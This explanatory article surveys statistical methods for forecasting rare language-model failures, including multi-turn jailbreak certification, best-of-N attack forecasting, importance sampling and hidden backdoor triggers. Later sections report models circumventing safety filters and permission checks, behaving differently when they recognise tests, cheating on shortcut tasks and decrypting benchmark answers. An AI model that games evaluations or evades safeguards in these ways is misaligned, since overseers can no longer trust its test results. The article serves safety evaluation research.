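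A deployer with logs can test on real conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this before it releases a model. Researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's reply, have the new model write another, and count the failures (OpenAI, *Deployment Simulation*). They tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at any data from real use.

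*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that its method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. For smaller changes, the method beat the challenging prompts in only two of five categories, and beat a forecast that reused the previous model's rate in only three of nine.

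The insurer could replay its own logs in the same way before switching models. Some error would remain, because next month's customers may differ from last month's and the replay may differ from the live service. OpenAI found tools the hardest part to reproduce. For example, a contract that was valid in the logged conversation may have lapsed since, so a fresh lookup would give the new model different information. Before its first launch, the insurer would have no logs from the assistant to replay. It could use transcripts of customers chatting with human staff, although people may write differently to a machine.

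### Certifying a distribution of conversations

Researchers can state exactly which distribution they are testing and sample from it at random, rather than hope that a test resembles real traffic. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) does this for conversations in which someone tries to extract dangerous information. Its method, C3LLM, needs only black-box access to the model.

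C3LLM starts with a harmful goal, such as making a toxin. Three language models write less harmful questions related to it, for instance about a historical figure connected with the subject. Each goal gets 100 questions. An embedding program measures how similar they are, and C3LLM links two questions if their similarity is between 0.4 and 0.8, so that linked questions are related but not near-copies. The questions and links form a graph. A conversation is a sequence of five different questions from the graph, and there are about nine billion possible sequences.

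C3LLM draws conversations from this space in four ways:

| Distribution | How C3LLM picks the five questions |
|---|---|
| Random with jailbreaks | Any questions, each with a 20% chance of following a *jailbreak*, a text meant to make the model drop its restrictions |
| Path | Each question has a link to the one before |
| Path to a harmful end | The same, but the last question must be close to the harmful goal |
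| Adaptive | Linked questions, which tend to move closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal |

For each goal and each distribution, Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations and calculated an exact 95% interval for the failure rate. GPT-4o judged the replies, and a conversation counted as a failure if any reply was harmful. The adaptive conversations count as separate trials because each starts afresh under the same fixed rule. C3LLM samples whole conversations, so it avoids the problem that turn-by-turn guarantees weaken as conversations get longer. If a tester knows only that each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99%, whatever came before, the guarantee for 20 turns is only $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decay by using patterns in how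 conversations move between topics.

The researchers tested six models, all of them now old, on 40 goals in cybercrime and 28 in chemical and biological weapons. These are the median lower and upper limits across the goals:

| Model | Cybercrime, random with jailbreaks | Cybercrime, adaptive | Chemical and biological, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–7% | 0.5–14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% | 0.1–11% |
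| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 32–61% | 10–34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 39–68% | 15–40% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 57–83% | 45–74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 54–81% | 21–49% |

Nova Premier's 7% is the upper limit for no failures in 50 conversations, so no model could score better on this test. It is slightly higher than the rule of three gives because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end. Wang and colleagues attribute much of Nova Premier's result to built-in guardrails, so the certificate describes a service and not only the model inside it.

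Claude Sonnet 4's cybercrime interval depended heavily on the distribution. It was 3–21% with random questions and jailbreaks, and 20–47% with adaptive ones. Both intervals can be correct because they apply to different distributions. Jailbreaks had little effect on the model, but it was more vulnerable to someone who backed off after a refusal and tried a related question. Models also sometimes refused a harmful question on its own but answered it when it came between harmless ones, which a test of single messages would miss.

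For gpt-oss-120b, the certified lower limit was more than five percentage points above the failure rate on single questions in 161 of 272 cases, but that far above the rate on ready-made five-question sequences in only 3. For that model at least, most of the extra failures came from testing conversations instead of single questions, and few came from sampling the conversations from a graph. C3LLM mainly adds a known population that the interval applies to.

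That population consists of questions written by three language models, and people who attack a service may write quite different ones. Longer conversations raised the bounds for several models in a small follow-up test, so a result for five questions may understate the risk at twenty. The interval also assumes GPT-4o's judgements are correct. If they are wrong, the certificate bounds how often GPT-4o reports a failure rather than how often one occurs. Up to about 14 of the 272 intervals for each model could be expected to miss the true value.

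The certificate also describes an average failure rate, while an attacker looks for the sequence most likely to cause a failure. A sequence might work every time, but if it is one of nine billion equally likely ones, 50 samples will almost certainly miss it and the average will hardly change. Wang and colleagues accept this. They assume that every model will give a catastrophic reply in some conversation, so they measure how common such conversations are.

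The insurer could build a similar graph from its customers' messages, with points such as "has my claim been approved?" and "your colleague already approved this". If it sampled 3,000 conversations from the graph and all passed, it could state a 0.1% bound and publish the exact distribution the bound applies to. The bound would not cover a repair invoice with hidden instructions unless someone had put one in the graph.

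## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

An input with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 will almost certainly pass the first time a tester tries it. If the tester sends it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^k = 1 - 0.999^{1{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

where $p$ is the elicitation probability and $k$ the number of attempts. After 10,000 attempts a failure is practically certain. A clean test only puts an upper limit on a failure rate, whereas the methods in this section try to forecast failures at a scale nobody has tested. To do that, they need assumptions about the failures that testers have not seen.

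Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeated sampling matters. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open-weight models. For each request, they first generated one output by always choosing the top-scoring token, then drew 10,000 random samples.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples |
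|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this rise may come from false alarms by the judge, which was itself a model, since even rare ones add up over 10,000 samples. But we clearly can't learn much from one output per request about what happens when thousands of people send the same request.

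### Predicting many attempts from a few

The obvious way to forecast is to put each input's failure rate over, say, 100 attempts into the formula above, but this predicts that inputs with no failures in those attempts will never fail, even though some of them might. Suppose the insurer sends each of 200 attack messages 100 times, and 60 of them win an undeserved refund at least once (invented figures). This method can then never forecast that more than 30% of the messages will work, however many attempts the forecast covers.

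Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead model how the elicitation probability varies from input to input. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and choose the curve that best fits the number of failures each input produced. After many attempts, the inputs that still haven't failed are mostly those with very low probabilities, and under this model their share shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. If $R_n$ is the share of inputs that fail at least once in $n$ attempts, the forecast for a larger number $N$ is

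$$R_N \approx 1 - (1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the insurer's 30% after 100 attempts becomes $1 - 0.7 \times 0.1^{0.3}$, or about 65%, after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two judges and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. Using 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing the letters of a request worked less often on the first attempt than using a program trained to write attacks, but had a higher success rate by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained program on 75%.

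*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method and explains why an older shortcut often fails. The shortcut plots success rates on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line through them, but at low numbers of attempts the curve may not have settled into its long-run shape. Kazdan and colleagues also make more attempts on the inputs that fail least often, since those determine what happens after thousands of attempts. In simulations, this helped most when a few inputs failed very rarely and many failed often, but they could not isolate the benefit on their real data.

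Both methods need only pass-or-fail results, so the insurer can use them through an ordinary API. The insurer should first remove any input that cannot fail. Under the beta model, every input eventually fails, but if the refund tool rejects anything above $50, no number of attempts will produce a $500 refund.

### Predicting many inputs from a few

Customers also send inputs that nobody tested. If the insurer tests 1,000 messages and then receives 1,000,000, the riskiest of the million is probably riskier than any it tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how much riskier it will be.

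They start by estimating the elicitation probability of every test query, including those whose outputs all passed. In most of their experiments they choose one forbidden text and multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. A query that has never failed can therefore still get a value such as $10^{-6}$. They then convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

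which rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small values.

Next they rank the queries. In a test of 1,000, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. Now let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. By definition $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$, so

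$$-\ln n = a\,Q(n) + b, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Jones and colleagues print $\ln n - b$ in this last step, but the minus sign does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign, as here. Finally, $p = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$ converts the forecast score back into a probability.

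Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$ (invented figures). The values of $-\ln p$ are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by two-thirds. A straight line in $\psi$ means that every further tenfold increase does the same:

| One query in | $-\ln p$ | Elicitation probability | |
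|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | forecast |

The formula gives the same answer, with $a \approx -5.68$ and $b \approx -19.5$. Using $\ln n - b$ instead of $\ln n + b$ would change the forecast for one query in 100,000 from 1.7% to 99.6%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the share of cases above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect this family by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training. The analogy is a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that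 it works, so the method has to be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, all designed to extract harmful information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now old models. Their method fitted a line to the ten highest scores, and for comparison they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

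| | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually fairly accurate but sometimes far off. The forecasts were better with more test queries. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

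They also forecast the chance that at least one output in a whole deployment matches the forbidden text. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. This chance can be high even if no single query is risky. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Another experiment is closer to the insurer's position because it varied the system prompt. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary business assistants and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, with each one, to choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer that would increase its own power. The line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, and the normal distribution's were off by 0.12. The line's advantage was much smaller when no test prompt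 had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a deployer most needs a forecast. In those cases its error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the normal distribution.

Most of these results depend on token probabilities. Jones and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't need them. They sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 times per query, or 500 if few queries had failed, and counted the failures. The forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. But 100 samples cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-4}$ from zero, because the smallest result above zero is 1%. The sampling version therefore works only if at least about ten of the test queries sometimes fail. The insurer in the worked example above could not have made its forecast by sampling, and that example is more typical of a well-behaved assistant.

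### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real messages to a chatbot that were labeled toxic in the dataset. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, from two open-weight families, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

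Those forecasts used only 44 test messages, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and the figures are for the worst size for each model. But in a related experiment with one small model, more test data did not eliminate the error. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test messages and too high with 25,000.

The forecast is reliable only if the logarithm of $S$ stays nearly straight well beyond the last test query and the test includes the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment. Suppose, hypothetically, that one conversation in 5,000 includes an invoice with hidden instructions. A month of real traffic would contain about 200 such conversations, but a random test of 1,000 conversations would have an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the line would describe only the other conversations.

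Chance also adds error, and with the usual ten scores it tends to make the forecast too high. A deployer can't rely on this as a safety margin, because leaving a kind of input out of the test can easily lower the forecast by more. To reduce forecast error, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but it requires access to the weights, so most deployers would need the provider to do it.

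### Sampling from a copy that fails more often

The forecasts above all start from elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to measure when they are small. *Importance sampling* reduces the cost. Angell and colleagues use a modified copy of the model that fails more often, draw outputs from the copy, and correct for the difference. For a fixed input, let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model produces output $y$, and $P'(y)$ the probability that the copy does. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge finds a failure and 0 otherwise. With $k$ outputs from the copy, the estimate is

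$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i)}{P'(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Suppose the copy produces every failing output 1,000 times as often as the original. If 50 of 500 samples from the copy fail, each failure is weighted by 0.001, and the estimated failure rate for the original is $50 \times 0.001 / 500$, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who drew 500 samples from the original would see no failures 95% of the time.

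In practice the ratio varies from output to output. The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every failing output that the original can. If the copy rarely produces a kind of failure the original is prone to, most runs will miss it and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional run will include such a failure and give it a very large weight. Angell and colleagues therefore choose the copy's settings to keep its outputs close to the original's failures.

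Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check estimates far below 1 in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too small to confirm by ordinary sampling.

### Small changes of wording

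With a cheaper way to measure single inputs, Angell and colleagues could ask how much the wording matters. They had another model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to trick the target. The estimated probability of a harmful output often moved by several orders of magnitude. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. These are the estimates for the original and for whichever of its 25 rewordings scored highest:

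| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The last column shows the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording would change the risk less. But the effect is real. When the researchers sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful outputs appeared after fewer samples.

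This makes a precise figure for one wording much less useful to the insurer than it looks. With a budget of 10,000 samples, the insurer would probably learn more by sampling 100 wordings 100 times each than by sampling one wording 10,000 times, even though each estimate would be rough.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the highest risk among the rest, and the forecasts were close. They split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request probably had versions in both parts. The result is therefore good evidence that a tester can forecast the risk of new wordings of requests already tested, but weaker evidence about requests on subjects the test didn't cover.

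### Estimating how many inputs cause a rare output

Much of this builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton took tiny models, with one to four layers, and removed the randomness from their output. They then asked what share of random inputs would make a model produce one particular token. They ran more than four billion inputs to find the true shares, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

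One group of methods used importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token and then corrected the estimate for having favored them. The best method in the other group, which did no such search, split the model's internal activations into two parts and treated the parts as independent. It then paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real cases into about four billion artificial ones. The search methods were more accurate, and both groups beat ordinary sampling.

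Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that estimate an output's probability without searching for inputs that produce it. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input beyond recovery, finding an input that gives one chosen output would be hopeless. The probability of that output would be easy to estimate, because all outputs are about equally likely, but a search that found no such input would give an estimate of zero.

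Parulekar and Liu (2026) confirm in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the search methods often estimate zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. They propose breaking a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. A chance of 1 in a billion, for example, is nine successive steps of 1 in 10. At each step, their program keeps the activations closest to producing the token and generates more like them. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this beat the recombination method on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The insurer might prefer such a method for leaks of customers' contracts, where a false alarm takes up some staff time but a missed failure could do far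 more harm.

A conversation about a claim is far longer than a single token. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare properties of whole texts, such as being very hard to read. The method oversamples unusual texts and then reweights them. The paper demonstrates it on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and describes the field as "still in its infancy".

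### What a deployer can use

| Method | What it estimates | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues; Kazdan and colleagues | share of inputs that fail within many attempts | pass or fail results |
| Jones and colleagues, by sampling | highest elicitation probability among many inputs | pass or fail results, with 100 or more samples per input |
| Jones and colleagues, main version | the same, for much rarer failures | the probability of a text the tester chooses |
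| Angell and colleagues | elicitation probability of one input | the weights |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | share of inputs that produce a rare token | the weights and an exact description of the inputs |

Even an API that returns token probabilities may not be enough for the third row, because it usually returns them only for the few most likely tokens, which will seldom include a forbidden token with a probability of $10^{-6}$. The insurer could run the last three methods on an open-weight model of similar ability, but the results would apply to that model, not the one its customers use. It would be more useful to ask its provider to run them on the insurer's own test conversations.

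### Attackers who adapt and inputs that change

Kazdan and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and have the same probability of success, and they explicitly exclude attackers who learn from earlier replies. Jones and colleagues also study only attackers who do not adapt. An attacker who does adapt can succeed far more often than a forecast based on the first message's elicitation probability would predict. In an invented example, a message has a 0.1% chance of winning an undeserved refund. If the attacker sends it ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 1%. If the attacker instead learns enough from each refusal to double the chance on the next attempt, it is 72%.

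Ordinary inputs also change, and Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted curve may not hold for a different set of requests from the one they tested. A deployer cannot rule out this problem by checking that this month's traffic looks much like the test. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their highest risks. In their construction, a new kind of input that makes up just two in every $N$ is enough to make a forecast for $N$ inputs fail. For example, after a flood, a few customers might describe their claims in a way that nobody had before, and a comparison of topics or languages would barely show the change.

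A deployer can allow for some change in inputs between testing and deployment if it is willing to set a limit on that change. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if inputs above any high risk score are at most $\rho$ times as common in deployment as in the test, the forecast for $N$ inputs should use $\rho N$. In the worked example, setting $\rho = 10$ raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 6.5%. The deployer has to choose $\rho$ by judgement or from past changes in the logs, and the adjustment does not protect against behaviour that is absent until a trigger appears.

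## Hidden triggers and the limits of outside querying

Two hypothetical versions of the insurer's assistant respond identically unless a customer quotes the reference number 58203917. When that happens, one version replies normally and the other issues a $50 refund, whatever the contract says. A tester who never sends this number, called a trigger, cannot tell which version the insurer has. Forecasting doesn't help either, because it extrapolates from inputs that come close to failing, and no input other than the trigger comes close here.

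### Where triggers come from

A trigger that someone plants on purpose is a *backdoor*. Anyone who trains a model, or can slip examples into its training data, may be able to teach it to respond in a chosen way to inputs with a certain feature and normally to everything else. The feature can be a single word, a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern spread over many words. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, planted several of these kinds of backdoor in four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. A defender can block a single word, but if the trigger is a writing style, the attacker can keep producing new triggers as the defender blocks old ones.

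Kaneko's models were laboratory models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misbehaviour in the company's own models as low, but a customer without the weights has to take that rating on trust. The report also lists as a limitation that some misbehaviour appearing only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

Ordinary training can produce triggers that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long-running tasks saw failures that pre-release tests had not captured, and that OpenAI paused access to the model. Long runs gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on its tests of the model, says that during internal use the model worked around safety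 filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. A tester could easily forget to reproduce a broken permission check. These accidental triggers are probably less clear-cut than planted ones, since the same circumstance may cause a failure on one occasion and not on the next.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can behave differently in a test if it notices signs that the situation isn't real. For the insurer, such a sign might be a customer called John Doe or a claim that is too tidy. Models can learn to look for these signs without being deliberately taught to. OpenAI found that its o3 model and newer ones reasoned more about their situation as they went through training meant to improve their capabilities. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost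 never recognising tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

Models often recognise tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models. Given a random test prompt and a random deployment prompt, the classifier would pick out the test more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

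Anthropic's system cards have repeatedly reported the problem of models suspecting that they are being tested. Anthropic left the full results for three families of extreme scenarios, such as blackmail, out of the Claude Haiku 4.5 card because the model so often said it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessors, although Anthropic had seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

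By November the company was measuring those effects with tools that read the model's internals. A judge gave each test transcript a score from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the model's recognition of a test seemed to have shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the results:

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
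|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema complains that the card hardly estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Without that, a customer can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 is safer or less safe than its test results suggest.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. There is evidence for both.

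Some evidence suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representations of being in a test. The model then cooperated with misuse modestly more often. Bharadwaj describes research by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single task and calls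 it very tentative.

Other results go the opposite way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with their decisions in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured. The Mythos 5.1 card includes cases in which the model complied even though Anthropic's tools suggested it believed that the scenario was fake and was testing whether it would refuse.

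A model that recognises a particular benchmark can spoil the result more directly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give any assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the evaluation.

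The insurer can run peralice's experiment on its own assistant through an ordinary API by sending the same conversations with and without a line that mentions a test. If the failure rates differ, the insurer knows that its results depend on whether the model treats the conversation as a test. Matching rates are only weak reassurance, because the model may have treated both versions as tests.

### How many queries it takes to meet a trigger

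In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) analyzes how much outside queries can reveal about a model with a hidden trigger. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger and $\delta$ the share of real inputs that do. If a tester draws $m$ inputs at random from the test distribution, the chance that none contains the trigger is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. By the rule of three, the tester needs about $3/\varepsilon$ queries for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

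| Trigger present in one test input per | Queries for a 95% chance of meeting it | Queries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

Three million conversations is three months of the insurer's traffic. A program could send that many, but the model may not misbehave every time the trigger appears. If it misbehaves only 30% of those times, the tester needs about 10 million queries to see at least one failure with the same confidence, and the judge still has to notice it.

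A planted trigger can be much rarer than one in a million. A randomly chosen eight-digit number has a one in 100 million chance of matching 58203917, so the insurer would need about 300 million conversations, each quoting a random reference number. If a model detected every test and behaved well in all of them, its trigger would in effect be the absence of a test. Then $\varepsilon$ would be zero, and no number of test inputs would reveal the problem.

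### Why a fixed test cannot separate two models

Srivastava's main theorem concerns how accurately a tester can estimate the failure rate in real use. The tester sees only outputs, draws inputs at random from the test distribution, and has no access to real traffic. Srivastava scores the harm in each conversation from 0 to 1. Let $L$ be the difference between the average harm with the trigger and without it. For the insurer's two versions $L = 1$, because the unsafe version always fails when the trigger is present and neither version fails otherwise. Whatever method the tester uses, its average error on at least one of the two models is at least

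$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one:

1. Flip a coin to decide which model the tester gets. The two models respond identically to every input without the trigger.
2. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of the tester's inputs contains the trigger. The results then carry no information about which model produced them, so the tester will report the same estimate for both.
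3. The true risks of the two models differ by at least $\delta L$. A single number cannot be close to both. If it lies exactly halfway between them, it is wrong by half the gap for each model, and moving it closer to one moves it further from the other.

This argument gives a half instead of the theorem's quarter. Srivastava's proof loses a factor of two because it counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint.

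Suppose a trigger appears in one test input per million but in 1% of real conversations, and the insurer runs 100,000 tests (invented figures). The formula gives

$$\frac{0.01}{4} \times 0.905 \approx 0.23\%$$

or about 2,300 conversations a month. The safe model would never fail and the unsafe one would fail 10,000 times a month, but in nine test runs out of ten the insurer would see exactly the same results from both.

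### Testers who adapt

To cover red teamers, who adapt to each reply, Srivastava imagines a model whose triggers lie scattered through the space of inputs according to a *hash function*, a rule whose outputs look random. Each input has probability $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, and the reply to one input contains no hint about any other. However cleverly the tester chooses, every new query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of success, so the chance of finding a trigger in $m$ queries is at most $m\varepsilon$. Srivastava concludes that the worst-case average error is at least

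$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

The theorem rules out a level of precision that hardly any deployer needs, so it does not show that skilled red teaming is no better than random sampling. With the same figures as before, the bound is about 0.2 conversations a month. A tester who ran no tests and always reported a failure rate of zero would be wrong by only about one failure a month on average.

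The bound is so small because scattered triggers are as rare in real use as in the test. On average $\delta$ equals $\varepsilon$, as Srivastava acknowledges, so there is no large hidden risk for the tester to miss. A simple secret is enough to create a large gap between the two if the people who use the trigger know it, without the computational assumptions that Srivastava argues are needed. An attacker who knows the insurer's reference number can quote it in every conversation and so make $\delta$ as large as they like. Even an adaptive tester still has to guess the number, and with 100 million possibilities, 100,000 different guesses have a 0.1% chance of including the right one.

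### Triggers protected by cryptography

Srivastava gets the large gap from a *trapdoor one-way function*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key, the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, $x$ and $\pi$. The model applies the function $f$ to $\pi$ and misbehaves if the result equals $x$. Someone who holds the trapdoor can reverse the function to find a matching $\pi$ for any $x$, and so turn any message into a trigger. In deployment every input can be a trigger, so $\delta = 1$. If each part is $n$ bits long, a tester who picks both parts at random finds a trigger about once in $2^n$ attempts, or once in $3 \times 10^{38}$ when $n = 128$. Srivastava concludes that no tester with realistic computing power can tell the safe model from the unsafe one appreciably better than chance.

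The theorem requires that the tester cannot compute $f$, even in the easy direction. Otherwise the tester could pick any $\pi$, compute $f(\pi)$, and send the two together as a trigger. Srivastava states this condition, but the proof also needs every matching pair $(\pi, f(\pi))$ to be hard to guess, which it does not assume. A function can be hard to reverse and still have a few pairs that are easy to guess. The textbook version of RSA, a widely used encryption method, maps 1 to 1 whatever the key, so a tester could try the pair (1, 1). Choosing a function without such pairs would repair the result.

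*Digital signatures* avoid both difficulties. A signature is a code, attached to a message, that anyone with the public key can check. If the scheme is secure, nobody can produce a new valid signature without the matching private key, even if they know exactly how the check works. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use such a scheme to show that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any machine learning model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) restates their guarantee: someone who can only query the backdoored model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. The guarantee depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, though breaking it would mean breaking a signature scheme.

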